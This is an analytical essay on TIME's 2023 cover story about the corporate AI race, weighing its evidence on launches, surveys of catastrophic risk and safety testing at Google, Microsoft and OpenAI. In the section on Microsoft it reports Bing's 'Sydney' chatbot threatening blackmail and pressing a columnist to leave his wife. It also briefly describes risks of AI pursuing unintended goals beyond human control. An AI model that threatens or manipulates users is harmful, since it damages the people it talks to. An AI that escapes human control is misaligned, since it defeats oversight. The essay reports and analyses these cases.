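# TIME's 2023 Cover Story "The AI Arms Race Is Changing Everything"

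## The cover story and the events it describes

*The AI Arms Race Is Changing Everything*, by Andrew R. Chow and Billy Perrigo, was the cover story of a double issue of the American news magazine TIME at the end of February 2023. It describes how technology companies rushed to release generative AI products, which produce new text, images or other content on request, after the San Francisco company OpenAI opened its chatbot ChatGPT to the public in November 2022. Chow and Perrigo argue that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and others were putting speed before safety, repeating the mistake social media companies had made when they put growth before safety.

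"Arms race" is a military term for a contest in which each side builds up because the other does. Applied to AI, it can mean rivalry between states or between companies. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a survey whose lead author is Dan Hendrycks of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, has separate parts on a military AI arms race and a "corporate AI race", in which companies compete to build and release AI products first. According to the survey, the market rewards the first product more than the safest one, so each company acts in its short-term interest and everyone ends up worse off. The cover story is almost entirely about the corporate race.

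### Publication and making

The cover story was online by 16 February 2023, when Perrigo posted a link to it on Twitter. The email newsletter Everyday AI reproduced the post in *Bing (or is it "Sydney") Loses It*. In the post, Perrigo summarized the story's argument that big technology companies used to hold back their most powerful AIs for safety reasons but had now stopped "because a new arms race is on", though the AIs were no safer.

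The cover story ran in TIME's double issue for 27 February to 6 March 2023. Magzter, an online newsstand, gives those dates on its page for the whole of TIME's February 27 issue (2023), but its page for the article gives 7 February to 6 March. The earlier start date can't be right, because the story quotes a speech made on 7 February, and because TIME's *Keeping AI in Check* (2023), an interview with Mira Murati of OpenAI, ran in a separate double issue for 13–20 February, which would have overlapped. The error is probably a typo, "07" for "27".

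Magzter's contents list has the story under two titles. The entry titled "The AI Arms Race Is Changing Everything" includes a question about whether technology companies are "making the same old mistakes". The other entry, "Machine Yearning", instead includes a statement that the companies are repeating what they did with social media.

Chow and Perrigo wrote the story quickly. They told subscribers in the newsletter announcing it that Edward Felsenthal, TIME's editor-in-chief, had asked for it "last week". Perrigo called it that week's cover story in a post on 16 February, so the request most likely came in the week of 6 February, when Google and Microsoft announced their chatbots within a day of each other. The pair drew on interviews from the preceding months with people at every level of the industry, from poor data labelers in Kenya, who tag material so that AI systems can learn from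 it, to chief executives.

The cover story's sharpest warning from inside the industry comes from Demis Hassabis, head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, who compared some people in the field to experimentalists who don't realize "they're holding dangerous material". *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025) dates that interview to November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out. Hassabis was therefore already worried about the pace of the field before the events the cover story describes.

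The reporters' earlier beats also shaped the piece. Chow had covered cryptocurrency and Perrigo had covered social media platforms, and in the newsletter they ask whether AI companies were learning from the public failures of those industries and whether the excitement was another round of fast money that would disappear. They also disclose that they use AI to transcribe interviews and brainstorm headlines.

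The cover shows a screenshot of a conversation in which Chow and Perrigo ask ChatGPT for its opinion of their headline. *OpenAI's ChatGPT Featured on TIME Magazine's Cover*, a report on 80 Level, a website for game and digital artists, quotes the reply. ChatGPT calls the title "thought-provoking" and "attention-grabbing" and suggests that it could "help raise public awareness" of AI's potential risks, but adds that some readers might find it "sensational or alarmist" and that it may miss the nuances of the topic. The reply concerns only the headline, so it has no weight as criticism of the article. The cover worked by showing readers the product instead of describing it. 80 Level counted it as the second time an OpenAI tool had featured on a major magazine's cover, after Cosmopolitan used the company's image generator for an astronaut in June 2022.

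### April 2022 to February 2023

The cover story rests on a sequence of releases and reactions that took ten months.

- 6 April 2022: OpenAI introduced Dall-E 2, a program that turns a written description into a picture. At first it admitted only selected people from a waitlist. This is restricted release, the practice of giving a model to chosen users before the public gets it, or instead.
- August 2022: Stability AI, a startup in London, released a competing image generator called Stable Diffusion to anyone who wanted it.
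- 30 November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public, free of charge.
- December 2022: Google's executives declared a "code red" over ChatGPT and sped up work on many AI products, as The Week's *How ChatGPT breathed new life into the internet search wars* recounts.
- January 2023: Microsoft agreed to put a reported $10 billion into OpenAI. The local business site WRAL TechWire places the deal a few weeks before Microsoft's own chatbot launch. By the end of the month a Google memo had told one of the company's AI teams to prioritize a response to ChatGPT.
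- 6 February 2023: Google announced its chatbot, Bard. An answer in the publicity material credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken years before. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell sharply two days later.
- 7 February 2023: Microsoft unveiled a version of its search engine, Bing, with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. "A race starts today," said Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, promising to move fast.

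The contest was already under way when Microsoft's Nadella said "today". Google had been alarmed for about two months and had announced its own product the day before, so his remark is better read as a challenge. In a demonstration video that WRAL TechWire describes, he says that Bing should take some of Google's share of the search market.

Google changed its position quickly. An Associated Press report published by Fortune (2023) on 1 February still described the company as the more cautious of the two about who could use its AI. A Google spokesperson, Lily Lin, would not confirm that a public chatbot was coming and said the company was continuing to test its technology internally "to make sure it's helpful and safe". Google announced Bard five days after the report.

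Neither Bard nor the new Bing was open to everyone when the cover story appeared, although Perrigo's post describes companies throwing open their doors. Google was showing Bard to selected users and did not open it to the public until 21 March. Two weeks after Bing's launch, CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, noted that the chatbot was still available only to a small group of invited testers. So in mid-February 2023, Stability AI and OpenAI had opened their products to the public, while Google and Microsoft were still restricting access, though they were showing products sooner and committing to them more publicly than before. The pressure to widen access was also clear, with over a million people joining Bing's waitlist in 48 hours, according to Everyday AI.

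### The argument

Chow and Perrigo open by claiming that for 300,000 years only humans could make something new, and "now we have company". They grant that AI was already everywhere, setting prices for medicine and houses and choosing the advertisements people see. But they say generative AI is different because the public can ask it for things directly, and they rank it as the most important technological breakthrough since social media. As evidence, they report that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, a level it reached faster than Instagram or TikTok did. That figure has a complicated origin, but nobody doubted that the growth was extraordinary.

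For several years AI laboratories had built models of this sort but mostly kept them in-house while they studied the dangers. The cover story traces this caution to the way the technology works. Modern AI runs on neural networks, programs that learn patterns from large amounts of data instead of following instructions written by a programmer. Developers cannot fully predict what these programs will produce, and the programs tend to repeat prejudices in the data. Microsoft had learned this in 2016, when its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages on Twitter within a day of its launch. After embarrassments like that, Google, Meta (the owner of Facebook) and OpenAI were reluctant to let the public use their best systems. Limiting access was part of their safety practice, along with testing and reviewing systems to find and reduce harm before and after release.

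According to the reporters, the release of Stable Diffusion ended the restraint. While every capable laboratory holds back, each loses little by being cautious. Once one company lets everybody in, the public has the technology anyway, and the other laboratories' caution only keeps people from using their products. Nathan Benaich, an investor who co-writes an annual report on the state of AI, told TIME that the release had shocked OpenAI and Google for this reason. OpenAI dropped the waitlist for Dall-E 2 in September 2022 and released ChatGPT two months later, reportedly with rivals in mind.

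The cover story's account depends most on the claim that Stable Diffusion's release pushed other companies to open their systems to the public, and it states this more confidently than its evidence supports. That evidence is the order of events and one investor's reading of them. The order fits other explanations too. OpenAI had begun inviting a million people from the Dall-E 2 waitlist in July 2022, a month before Stable Diffusion came out, so it was already widening access on its own schedule. The cover story also reports another motive, a growing belief among developers that public release is the responsible course, since companies learn from how people use a system and society gets time to adjust. Stable Diffusion may well have hurried OpenAI along, but it is harder to believe that the whole industry would have kept its systems private without it.

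The reporters then write that research on keeping the tools safe was taking "a back seat" as companies rushed to profit from the boom. They point to harms that had already appeared: Bard's telescope error, false answers from Bing, deepfakes (realistic but fake images and videos of real people), lawsuits from artists whose work had gone into training data, and the Kenyan workers whom an OpenAI contractor paid under $2 an hour to read violent and abusive text. These examples show that flawed products were reaching the public and harming people, but not that any company had cut its safety work because of a competitor. That claim is about decisions inside companies and needs evidence from inside them. The Kenyan workers did this work in 2021 and early 2022, before the race began.

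The reporters expect things to get worse because of what happened with social media. Social media companies promised connection, and the reporters attribute the damage to how the companies made money rather than to connection itself. The companies arranged feeds to hold attention and sold advertising against it, which left society with misinformation, a weakened news business and unhappy teenagers. AI could go the same way, because Google and Microsoft were putting chatbots into search engines first, where the money was. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, told TIME that search was the worst possible use for a technology that so often gets facts wrong.

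The analogy with social media works well for incentives, because in both cases a company can earn money now from a product whose harms fall later and on other people. It fits the harms themselves less well. Social media feeds did damage by getting better at keeping people scrolling, as their owners wanted, while the chatbots of early 2023 mostly embarrassed their owners by making things up. Investors punished Alphabet for Bard's mistake within days, but social media companies faced no such prompt reaction over misinformation. The analogy would hold fully only if AI companies found a business model that rewarded the harm, and few had settled on any business model by February 2023.

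The cover story also describes two dangers larger than these near-term troubles. The first is existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. If future systems could improve themselves without human help, they might pursue goals that nobody intended, and people might be unable to stop them. Alignment research tries to prevent this by making AI systems pursue what people intend. The reporters cite an estimate that only 80 to 120 researchers worldwide were working on alignment full-time, compared with thousands of engineers making the systems more capable. Hassabis's warning about dangerous material is part of this argument. The second danger is concentrated corporate power, which would remain even if alignment succeeded. Companies that own aligned AI on which the whole economy depends could charge what they like for it and become as powerful as states, while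 answering mainly to their shareholders.

Chow and Perrigo acknowledge that Silicon Valley had made similar promises before, citing the metaverse, cryptocurrency and abandoned electric scooters. They also concede that a financial bubble was forming around AI. But they argue that AI, unlike those earlier technologies, was already useful to ordinary consumers and was improving very quickly. In the newsletter, they wrote that "this time is different" and told readers to be at least as concerned as excited. Because their argument rests on the technology's usefulness rather than its share prices, a crash in AI stocks would not have refuted it. The argument also connects the hopes for AI to the fears about it, since a product that nobody wanted could hardly have set off a race.

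## How its sources, figures and forecasts hold up

Much of the cover story's evidence came from other people's work. Chow and Perrigo worked quickly, drawing on interviews they already had, as well as company announcements, press reports, surveys and estimates. TIME published a correction on 8 March 2023, too late for the print issue, whose last date was 6 March.

### What each kind of source can show

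Company statements are good evidence of what a company released and when, but poor evidence of why. Nadella's line about a race starting came from a product launch, where Microsoft wanted to look like a challenger. Even statements that seem to go against a company's interest can have a commercial purpose. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called ChatGPT "incredibly limited" and warned people not to rely on it for anything important. Kevin Roose (2023), in his New York Times column *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, reported that Altman worried that hype would provoke regulators and inflate expectations of later products.

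Press reports from inside the companies give more direct evidence of how decisions were made. Roose learned from people with knowledge of OpenAI that the company had planned to launch its next model, GPT-4, in early 2023 along with a few chatbots. In mid-November 2022, its executives instead told staff to release a chatbot within two weeks, using older technology. Some executives worried that rivals would release one first, and they also hoped that user feedback would improve the newer model. This supports the cover story's account of ChatGPT's launch much better than the order of events does. Still, the sources were anonymous, OpenAI declined to comment, and a hurried launch doesn't necessarily mean that safety tests were skipped. The cover story also uses other outlets' reports of internal Google documents about risk. Such documents are more candid than press releases because they are written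 for staff, but TIME's reporters depended on what those outlets had chosen to quote.

The interviewees differed in how close they were to events. Hassabis ran one of the competing laboratories and had a commercial reason to play down the danger, so his warning deserves weight as a statement of his own view. Mitchell had helped lead Google's AI ethics team until the company dismissed her in 2021. Her objection to chatbots in search was a judgment about the technology, so she didn't need to know any company's current plans to make it. Benaich described from outside how OpenAI and Google had reacted to a competitor, a claim that needed a source with first-hand knowledge.

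TIME's own investigation of data workers in Kenya is the best-documented material in the cover story. Perrigo published it in January 2023, using internal documents, payslips and interviews with four people who worked on the project. OpenAI had hired the outsourcing company Sama to label passages describing sexual abuse, violence and hate speech. The workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI had contracted to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. Sama disputed parts of the account, including how many passages it expected workers to read in a shift.

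However, the investigation is awkward evidence that safety was neglected. OpenAI used the labels to build a filter that detects toxic text, in order to make ChatGPT less offensive. It was therefore doing safety work, but doing it cheaply and in a way that harmed the people who had to read the worst of the internet.

### ChatGPT's users

The figure of 100 million monthly ChatGPT users in January 2023 came from a study by the bank UBS, not from OpenAI. Reuters reported it in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023). The study relied on data from Similarweb, a company that estimates web traffic, which put ChatGPT at about 13 million unique visitors a day in January, more than double December's level. Many outlets repeated the 100 million figure. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop, wrote in *How popular is ChatGPT?* that these reports all seem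 to lead back to Similarweb, and thought it reasonable to accept the number for the time being.

Roose published a much lower figure on 3 February. Two people with knowledge of the numbers told him that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day. The software developer Simon Willison, in a blog post also titled *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, considered Roose's figure much more reliable because Similarweb relies on data that some browser extensions collect.

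Different definitions of a "user" might explain the gap between 30 million and 100 million, but not the gap in the daily figures, since 13 million visitors must make at least 13 million visits. If Roose's sources had numbers that were a few weeks old, that could explain only part of the daily gap. Similarweb estimated that there were 28 million visits on 31 January and that traffic had been growing by 3.4% a day, which multiplies it by about 2.7 in a month. At that rate, the daily figure a month earlier would have been about ten million, still twice Roose's, so at least one of the sources was probably far off.

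OpenAI could have settled the matter but preferred to keep quiet. Roose reports that when its president, Greg Brockman, tweeted in December that ChatGPT had two million users, Altman asked him to delete the tweet. *OpenAI says ChatGPT usage has doubled since last year* (Willison, 2024) notes that the company announced more than 200 million weekly users in August 2024, twice the number of the previous November. So OpenAI did have 100 million users a week by November 2023, but that is little evidence of how many it had in January of that year.

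The cover story's comparison with Instagram is still correct using the lower number, because Instagram took nearly a year to reach 10 million users. The claim that ChatGPT reached 100 million users faster than TikTok did depends entirely on Similarweb's estimate.

### How many researchers fear a catastrophe

The cover story says that nearly half of the AI researchers in a 2022 survey saw at least a 10% chance of AI leading to catastrophe. The number is accurate, but the survey question was narrower in one way and vaguer in another than the story suggests.

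For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts emailed about 4,271 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. It received 738 responses (17%), some of them partial. AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would exist at some point. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, the worst of which was "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability for that outcome was 5% and the mean was 14%. Forty-eight percent of respondents gave it at least 10%, while a quarter gave it zero.

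A researcher who doubted that anyone would ever build such machines could therefore still have given a high answer. Extinction was also only an example of an extremely bad outcome. But neither point seems to have changed the typical answer much. AI Impacts also asked some respondents, without the condition, how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median was again 5%.

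Another group of respondents was asked more specifically about extinction or disempowerment because humans fail to control AI. Their median was 10%, higher than for the general question, even though a specific event can't be more likely than the general one that includes it. AI Impacts suggests that this could be noise between random groups or the common tendency to find a detailed story more believable, and under either explanation the percentages are rough.

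The group repeated the survey in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reported the results in a journal two years later. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, has separately objected to the phrase "arms race".

| | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Publication venues | 2 | 6 |
| Respondents | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 17% | 15% |
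| Gave 10% or more to an "extremely bad" outcome | 48% | 38% |
| Median chance of extinction or similar from AI | 5% | 5% |
| Even odds of high-level machine intelligence by | 2060 | 2047 |

On the question the cover story used, the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction fell by ten points in a year when ChatGPT spread and researchers brought their forecasts of human-level AI forward by 13 years. The wider pool of respondents probably doesn't explain the fall, since Grace and colleagues found similar opinions at the old and new venues. Across all the wordings, the share ranged from 38% to 51%, so "nearly half" is near the top of the range. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for halting the race, cites the 38% figure as evidence of a "broad consensus" that misaligned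 AI is a significant threat, but a minority of respondents is weak support for a consensus.

Critics have attacked the survey itself, including in a Scientific American article titled *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. One concern is that people who already fear AI are more likely to reply. AI Impacts responds in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods that the 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that 95% of those who answered one question reached the end. Stronger evidence against this bias is that the median was still 5% among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Self-selection can produce much larger numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports responses to a similar question from the audience of an event at Harvard, where the median answer before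 the event was between 40% and 60%.

The answers are harder to defend as forecasts. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. The 2023 respondents gave even odds of machines beating humans at every task by 2047, but even odds of all occupations becoming automatable only by 2116, 69 years later, though the two events are nearly the same. Many AI experts also have limited exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey. The cover story was justified in using the 2022 results to show that the worry was common in the field, but they are much weaker evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

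AI Impacts ran another edition in 2024 and promised the results soon, but the 2023 answers remain the usual benchmark. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, still used them in November 2026 to compare researchers with chatbots. Other recent surveys have asked different things:

- Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers no on the basis of a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers, which had a 4% response rate by AI Impacts' account. This need not contradict the earlier results, because someone can put extinction at 5% and worry more about other things.
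- *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks. They gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if business went on as usual. But a financial loss of over $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, which is a very long way from extinction.
- More than half of the AI researchers in a survey covered by Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That is an opinion about policy, and people can hold it at quite different levels of fear.

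### Alignment researchers and computing power

Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, gave TIME the estimate of 80 to 120 full-time alignment researchers. Conjecture knew the field well, but it also stood to gain if readers thought the field was too small. The total depends heavily on who is counted. Stephen McAleese, who tallies the staff of safety organizations in posts on the forum LessWrong, counted about 300 technical AI safety researchers in 2022, a broader category than alignment researchers. McAleese's 2025 count was about 600, plus about 500 people in governance and other non-technical work.

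The technical side had therefore roughly doubled in three years, and Conjecture's number is now out of date. The imbalance the cover story described remains, because 600 people are still few beside the thousands of engineers working on capabilities. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, 69% of the researchers surveyed thought society should give safety research more priority, up from 49% in 2016.

The cover story's figure for computing power, a doubling every six to ten months, matches *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), in which Jaime Sevilla and colleagues estimated how much computation developers had used to train notable AI systems. Computation grows 2^(12/6), or 4, times a year if it doubles every six months, and 2^(12/10), or about 2.3, times a year if it doubles every ten. Over four years, the faster rate gives 256 times as much computation and the slower rate about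 28 times.

The range "six to ten months" combines two trends that the study measured separately. The computation used to train AI systems in general had doubled every six months since about 2010, while the computation used for a group of unusually large models that began to appear around 2015 had doubled every ten months. The large models were the ones in the corporate race, so the slower rate was the relevant one at the time. In 2024, however, Epoch AI, the research group Sevilla directs, estimated faster growth for the leading models, at four to five times a year, or a doubling every five to six months. The cover story's range was therefore, if anything, too cautious about them. But the range covers only training computation, and a model trained with four times as much computation is not four times as capable.

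### Advertising and publishers

The cover story predicted that AI search would make its money from advertising, as the older internet did. This has largely happened. In March 2023, within weeks of publication, Microsoft said it was exploring advertisements in Bing's chatbot. Google began placing them in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, for American phone users in October 2024. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called advertising a "last resort" in 2024, but in January 2026 the company announced that it would test advertisements in the United States on ChatGPT's free plan and its cheapest paid plan. OpenAI says the advertisements are separate from the answers and don't influence them.

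The comparison with social media lacked a supporting business model in early 2023. Advertising could supply one, since a company that sells ads earns more when people stay longer. Ads have since arrived, but that doesn't show that any company has tuned its chatbot to hold people's attention.

Publishers, including TIME, have begun selling advertisements meant to be read by AI systems. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026), a later TIME article, has a block of sponsored facts about the Project Management Institute between its headline and its story, so a program reading the page from the top would reach the advertisement before the journalism. The block is labeled as sponsored, and the page's code marks it as an advertisement aimed at agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks such as browsing for a user.

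The cover story's other commercial forecast was that AI search would cut the traffic publishers depend on. The Pew Research Center tested this in 2025 using browsing records that 900 American adults had agreed to share. The records covered nearly 69,000 Google searches in March of that year, about 18% of which produced an AI summary. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to a results page with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to a page without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one.

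Pew did not assign the summaries at random. Google shows them more often for long searches and for questions, where people may want a quick answer and would click less anyway, so some of the gap must come from the kind of search. Google has also disputed the study's method. Still, people clicked about half as often when a summary appeared, which is a large difference in the direction the cover story predicted.

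TIME has since found income from AI companies. In June 2024 it signed a multi-year agreement that gives OpenAI access to its archive, and a month later it joined a program in which the AI search company Perplexity shares advertising revenue with publishers. Both deals came more than a year after the cover story, so they can't have influenced it, but they are relevant to TIME's later coverage of these companies.

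## Evidence on whether competition weakened safety practice

The cover story's central claim is that competition led AI companies to put speed before safety. For this to be true, companies must have accepted lower safety standards than they otherwise would have, and competition must have been the reason. Most of the well-known episodes are much better evidence for one of these points than for the other.

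### Why a company might cut safety work

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three worked at OpenAI, set out the economic argument before ChatGPT existed. The paper's definition of responsible development includes testing a system, studying its likely social effects and being willing to delay or abandon it, all of which takes time and money. A company that is sure of being first will still do some of this, because dangerous products drive away customers and lead to lawsuits. But if several companies are close together and the first gets the biggest reward, a company that spends time on testing may lose its lead. When one company cuts its testing to go faster, the others fall behind and have a reason to cut theirs too. The companies then end up in roughly the same order as before, but with more dangerous products.

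Suppose companies A and B must each decide whether to test a new model fully or cut the tests short. The payoffs in this table are invented, and higher numbers are better.

| | B tests fully | B cuts tests |
|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 8 |
| A cuts tests | A gets 8, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If B tests fully, A gets 8 by cutting and 6 by testing. If B cuts, A gets 3 by cutting and 1 by testing. A therefore does better by cutting, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both cut and each gets 3, when each could have had 6 if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma.

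If p is the probability, in A's view, that B will test fully, A expects 6p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 5p from testing and 8p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 5p from cutting. Cutting is therefore better by 2, however much A trusts B to test. If customers leave a company that cuts tests when its rival doesn't, and its payoff falls from 8 to 5, cutting is worth 3 + 2p and A does better by testing when p is above 2/3. If courts or regulators instead impose a penalty of 3 on any company that cuts, cutting is worth only 5p and testing is better at every value of p.

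Askell and colleagues use costs of this kind to explain why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. Regulation, liability, self-regulation and customers' choices together make failures expensive for the company responsible. These pressures were weaker in AI. Buyers can't easily judge how safe a neural network is, its developers struggle to measure this too, and many of the harms affect people who never bought the product.

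Askell and colleagues offered this as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios, not a forecast. The analysis depends on a real advantage to being first, and in many industries latecomers do better. It also assumes that companies care only about profit, which Askell and colleagues don't believe. Real companies also deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier than in a single game. The theory gives good reason to expect lower standards in a close race, but it doesn't prove that any company lowered them.

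### Google after ChatGPT

Google is the best case for comparing one company before and after a rival's launch. In 2020 it judged its chatbot Meena too risky to release, according to The New York Times' *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution* (April 2023), which drew on internal documents and 15 current and former employees of the two companies. According to The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, changed the company's agenda within nine days of ChatGPT's release and sent its top lawyer, Kent Walker, to bring the executives who reviewed new technology into line. Jen Gennai, who ran Google's Responsible Innovation group, described Walker's message to her staff in a recording: "This is the company priority."

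In January 2023, The New York Times described an internal Google presentation containing a plan to "recalibrate" the level of risk the company would take in releasing AI. The presentation also introduced a "Green Lane", a faster route through the reviews that check whether products are fair and ethical. Altman tweeted that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase" and promised that OpenAI would keep lowering the risk it accepted as its models became more powerful. Google again responded publicly with Lin's assurance about internal testing.

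In March 2023, two of Gennai's reviewers recommended blocking Bard's release. Two people familiar with the process told The New York Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai replied that reviewers weren't supposed to say whether Bard should go ahead because it was an experiment. She said she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added some risks to the review. Google said it had limited Bard's initial release because of these debates.

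The presentation and the recording are strong evidence that a competitor's success made Google accept more risk. It is harder to say how much protection the public lost, because a faster review may catch the same problems and Bard was not the same system as Meena. Timnit Gebru, a former leader of Google's Ethical AI team, doubted that the earlier caution had much to do with safety. In a Washington Post report, reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023), she said that people who warned of harms had never had power at Google. In her view, the company had been slow because it lacked a business reason to risk its reputation. If she is right, ChatGPT removed a commercial reason for caution, but that caution had still kept unready products away from the public.

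The same report describes similar pressure at Meta, where employees circulated memos urging faster approval of AI projects. Meta had released a chatbot, Blenderbot, three months before ChatGPT, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, complained that the chatbot was boring "because it was made safe". Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, replied that the company wanted efficient reviews but making the right decisions came first. The memos are not evidence that Meta lowered a standard.

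### Microsoft and Bing's threats

In March 2023 Sam Schillace, a technology executive at Microsoft, emailed colleagues that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry then about "things that can be fixed later". He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run, sometimes by a matter of weeks. This is the first-mover assumption from the theory, and Schillace was in a position to act on it. But Bing's chatbot had launched a month earlier, so the email can't have influenced that launch, and The New York Times doesn't connect it to any specific test Microsoft skipped. Natasha Crampton, the company's chief responsible AI officer, said that six years of work on ethics had allowed Microsoft to "move nimbly and thoughtfully".

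Microsoft's cuts to its ethics staff are weaker evidence. It moved most of its Ethics and Society team to other groups in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and laid off the rest in March 2023. Fortune (2023) gave two possible explanations, the race and the general trend of layoffs. Technology companies had shed more than 300,000 workers since the previous year, according to a later Fortune report (2023), and Meta, Amazon and Google had also shrunk their responsible AI teams. Crampton said that hundreds of Microsoft employees still worked on ethics. The cuts coincided with the race, but Microsoft might have made them anyway to save money.

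The chatbot misbehaved publicly within days of its launch. It called itself "Sydney" in hundreds of conversations, according to Time's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* (2025). It sent one professor the message "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you", then deleted it. It also tried to persuade Roose, the New York Times columnist, to leave his wife. It had no means of carrying out its threats, and Microsoft soon reined it in. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, told NPR (2023) that the company hadn't expected people to talk to it for hours, and that the incidents were "a handful of examples" among a million testers.

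Long conversations may have surprised Microsoft, but it should have expected hostile replies. Fortune (2023) found that a user in India had complained on the company's support forum on 23 November 2022 that a Microsoft chatbot named Sydney had answered "you are irrelevant and doomed". The Star (2023) reported that Microsoft had spent months adjusting its models to fix such behavior. The company told Futurism that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature based on earlier models.

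Microsoft says that it and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to catch problems before release, and that the board's process covered GPT-4. But Microsoft tested GPT-4 in Bing in India without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice, according to a New Yorker investigation summarized by Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet. Microsoft first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4, then confirmed it. OpenAI had also warned Microsoft more broadly to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing, according to a Wall Street Journal report covered by The Siasat Daily.

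There is good evidence that Microsoft's safety practice failed, but much less about why. The user's complaint came a week before ChatGPT's release, so Microsoft was testing Sydney on the public before ChatGPT's success could have hurried it. Microsoft did want some of Google's share of the search market, and that rivalry may well have made it impatient, but none of these accounts shows that the rivalry was why it bypassed the board.

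A year later, chatbots had become much tamer. In The New York Times' *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife*, Roose wrote that the most common complaint he heard from users was that chatbots were too boring and refused too many requests. Companies had competed throughout that year, so competition evidently doesn't stop them from fixing faults that embarrass them in front of customers. The greater worry is about dangers that customers can't see and only testing reveals, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

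### Launches and testing at OpenAI

Roose had reported that fear of rivals helped speed up ChatGPT's release. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel were more specific in The Atlantic in November 2023, reporting that a rumor had spread inside OpenAI that Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI employees, was developing a chatbot. In a passage that Willison (2023) quoted, they add that many employees who weren't directly involved, including some in safety roles, didn't realize ChatGPT had launched. Staff who bet on how many users it would have in its first week guessed 100,000 at most.

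The rumor is further evidence that competition brought the launch forward. That the launch surprised some safety staff doesn't show that OpenAI dropped any tests, because those employees weren't working on it. The low guesses also suggest that OpenAI didn't see the launch as a major decision, so it is a poor example of a company knowingly compromising safety to beat competitors.

Before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, some members of its safety team felt pressured to rush new tests for catastrophic risks to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders, according to a Washington Post report reprinted by the Sun Journal. The testers completed the evaluations in one week, and OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. A member of the team that ran the tests said a week had been enough, but admitted that the timing was "squeezed" and "just not the best way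 to do it". The team had also agreed on a fallback of launching an earlier version if the results were alarming. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners".

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, a safety report on the model, describes a much longer effort by more than 100 outside "red teamers", people who attack a system to find its flaws. They worked from early March to late June 2024, continuing after the launch. The long program and the hurried week both happened, but they covered different tests. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling far more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Almost the same phrase had appeared in the cover story 15 months earlier. However, the insiders blamed a deadline, and it is only an inference, though a plausible one, that a competitor prompted it.

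Insiders linked competition to shorter safety testing in an April 2025 Financial Times report on OpenAI's o3 model. Eight people, some on OpenAI's staff and some outside testers, said they had days for work that used to get months, according to JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), a reposted summary of the report. Testers had been given six months with GPT-4 and found some of its worrying capabilities only after two months, so a test lasting less than a week could easily miss such problems. The sources said OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with competitors, which The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* lists as Meta, Google and xAI.

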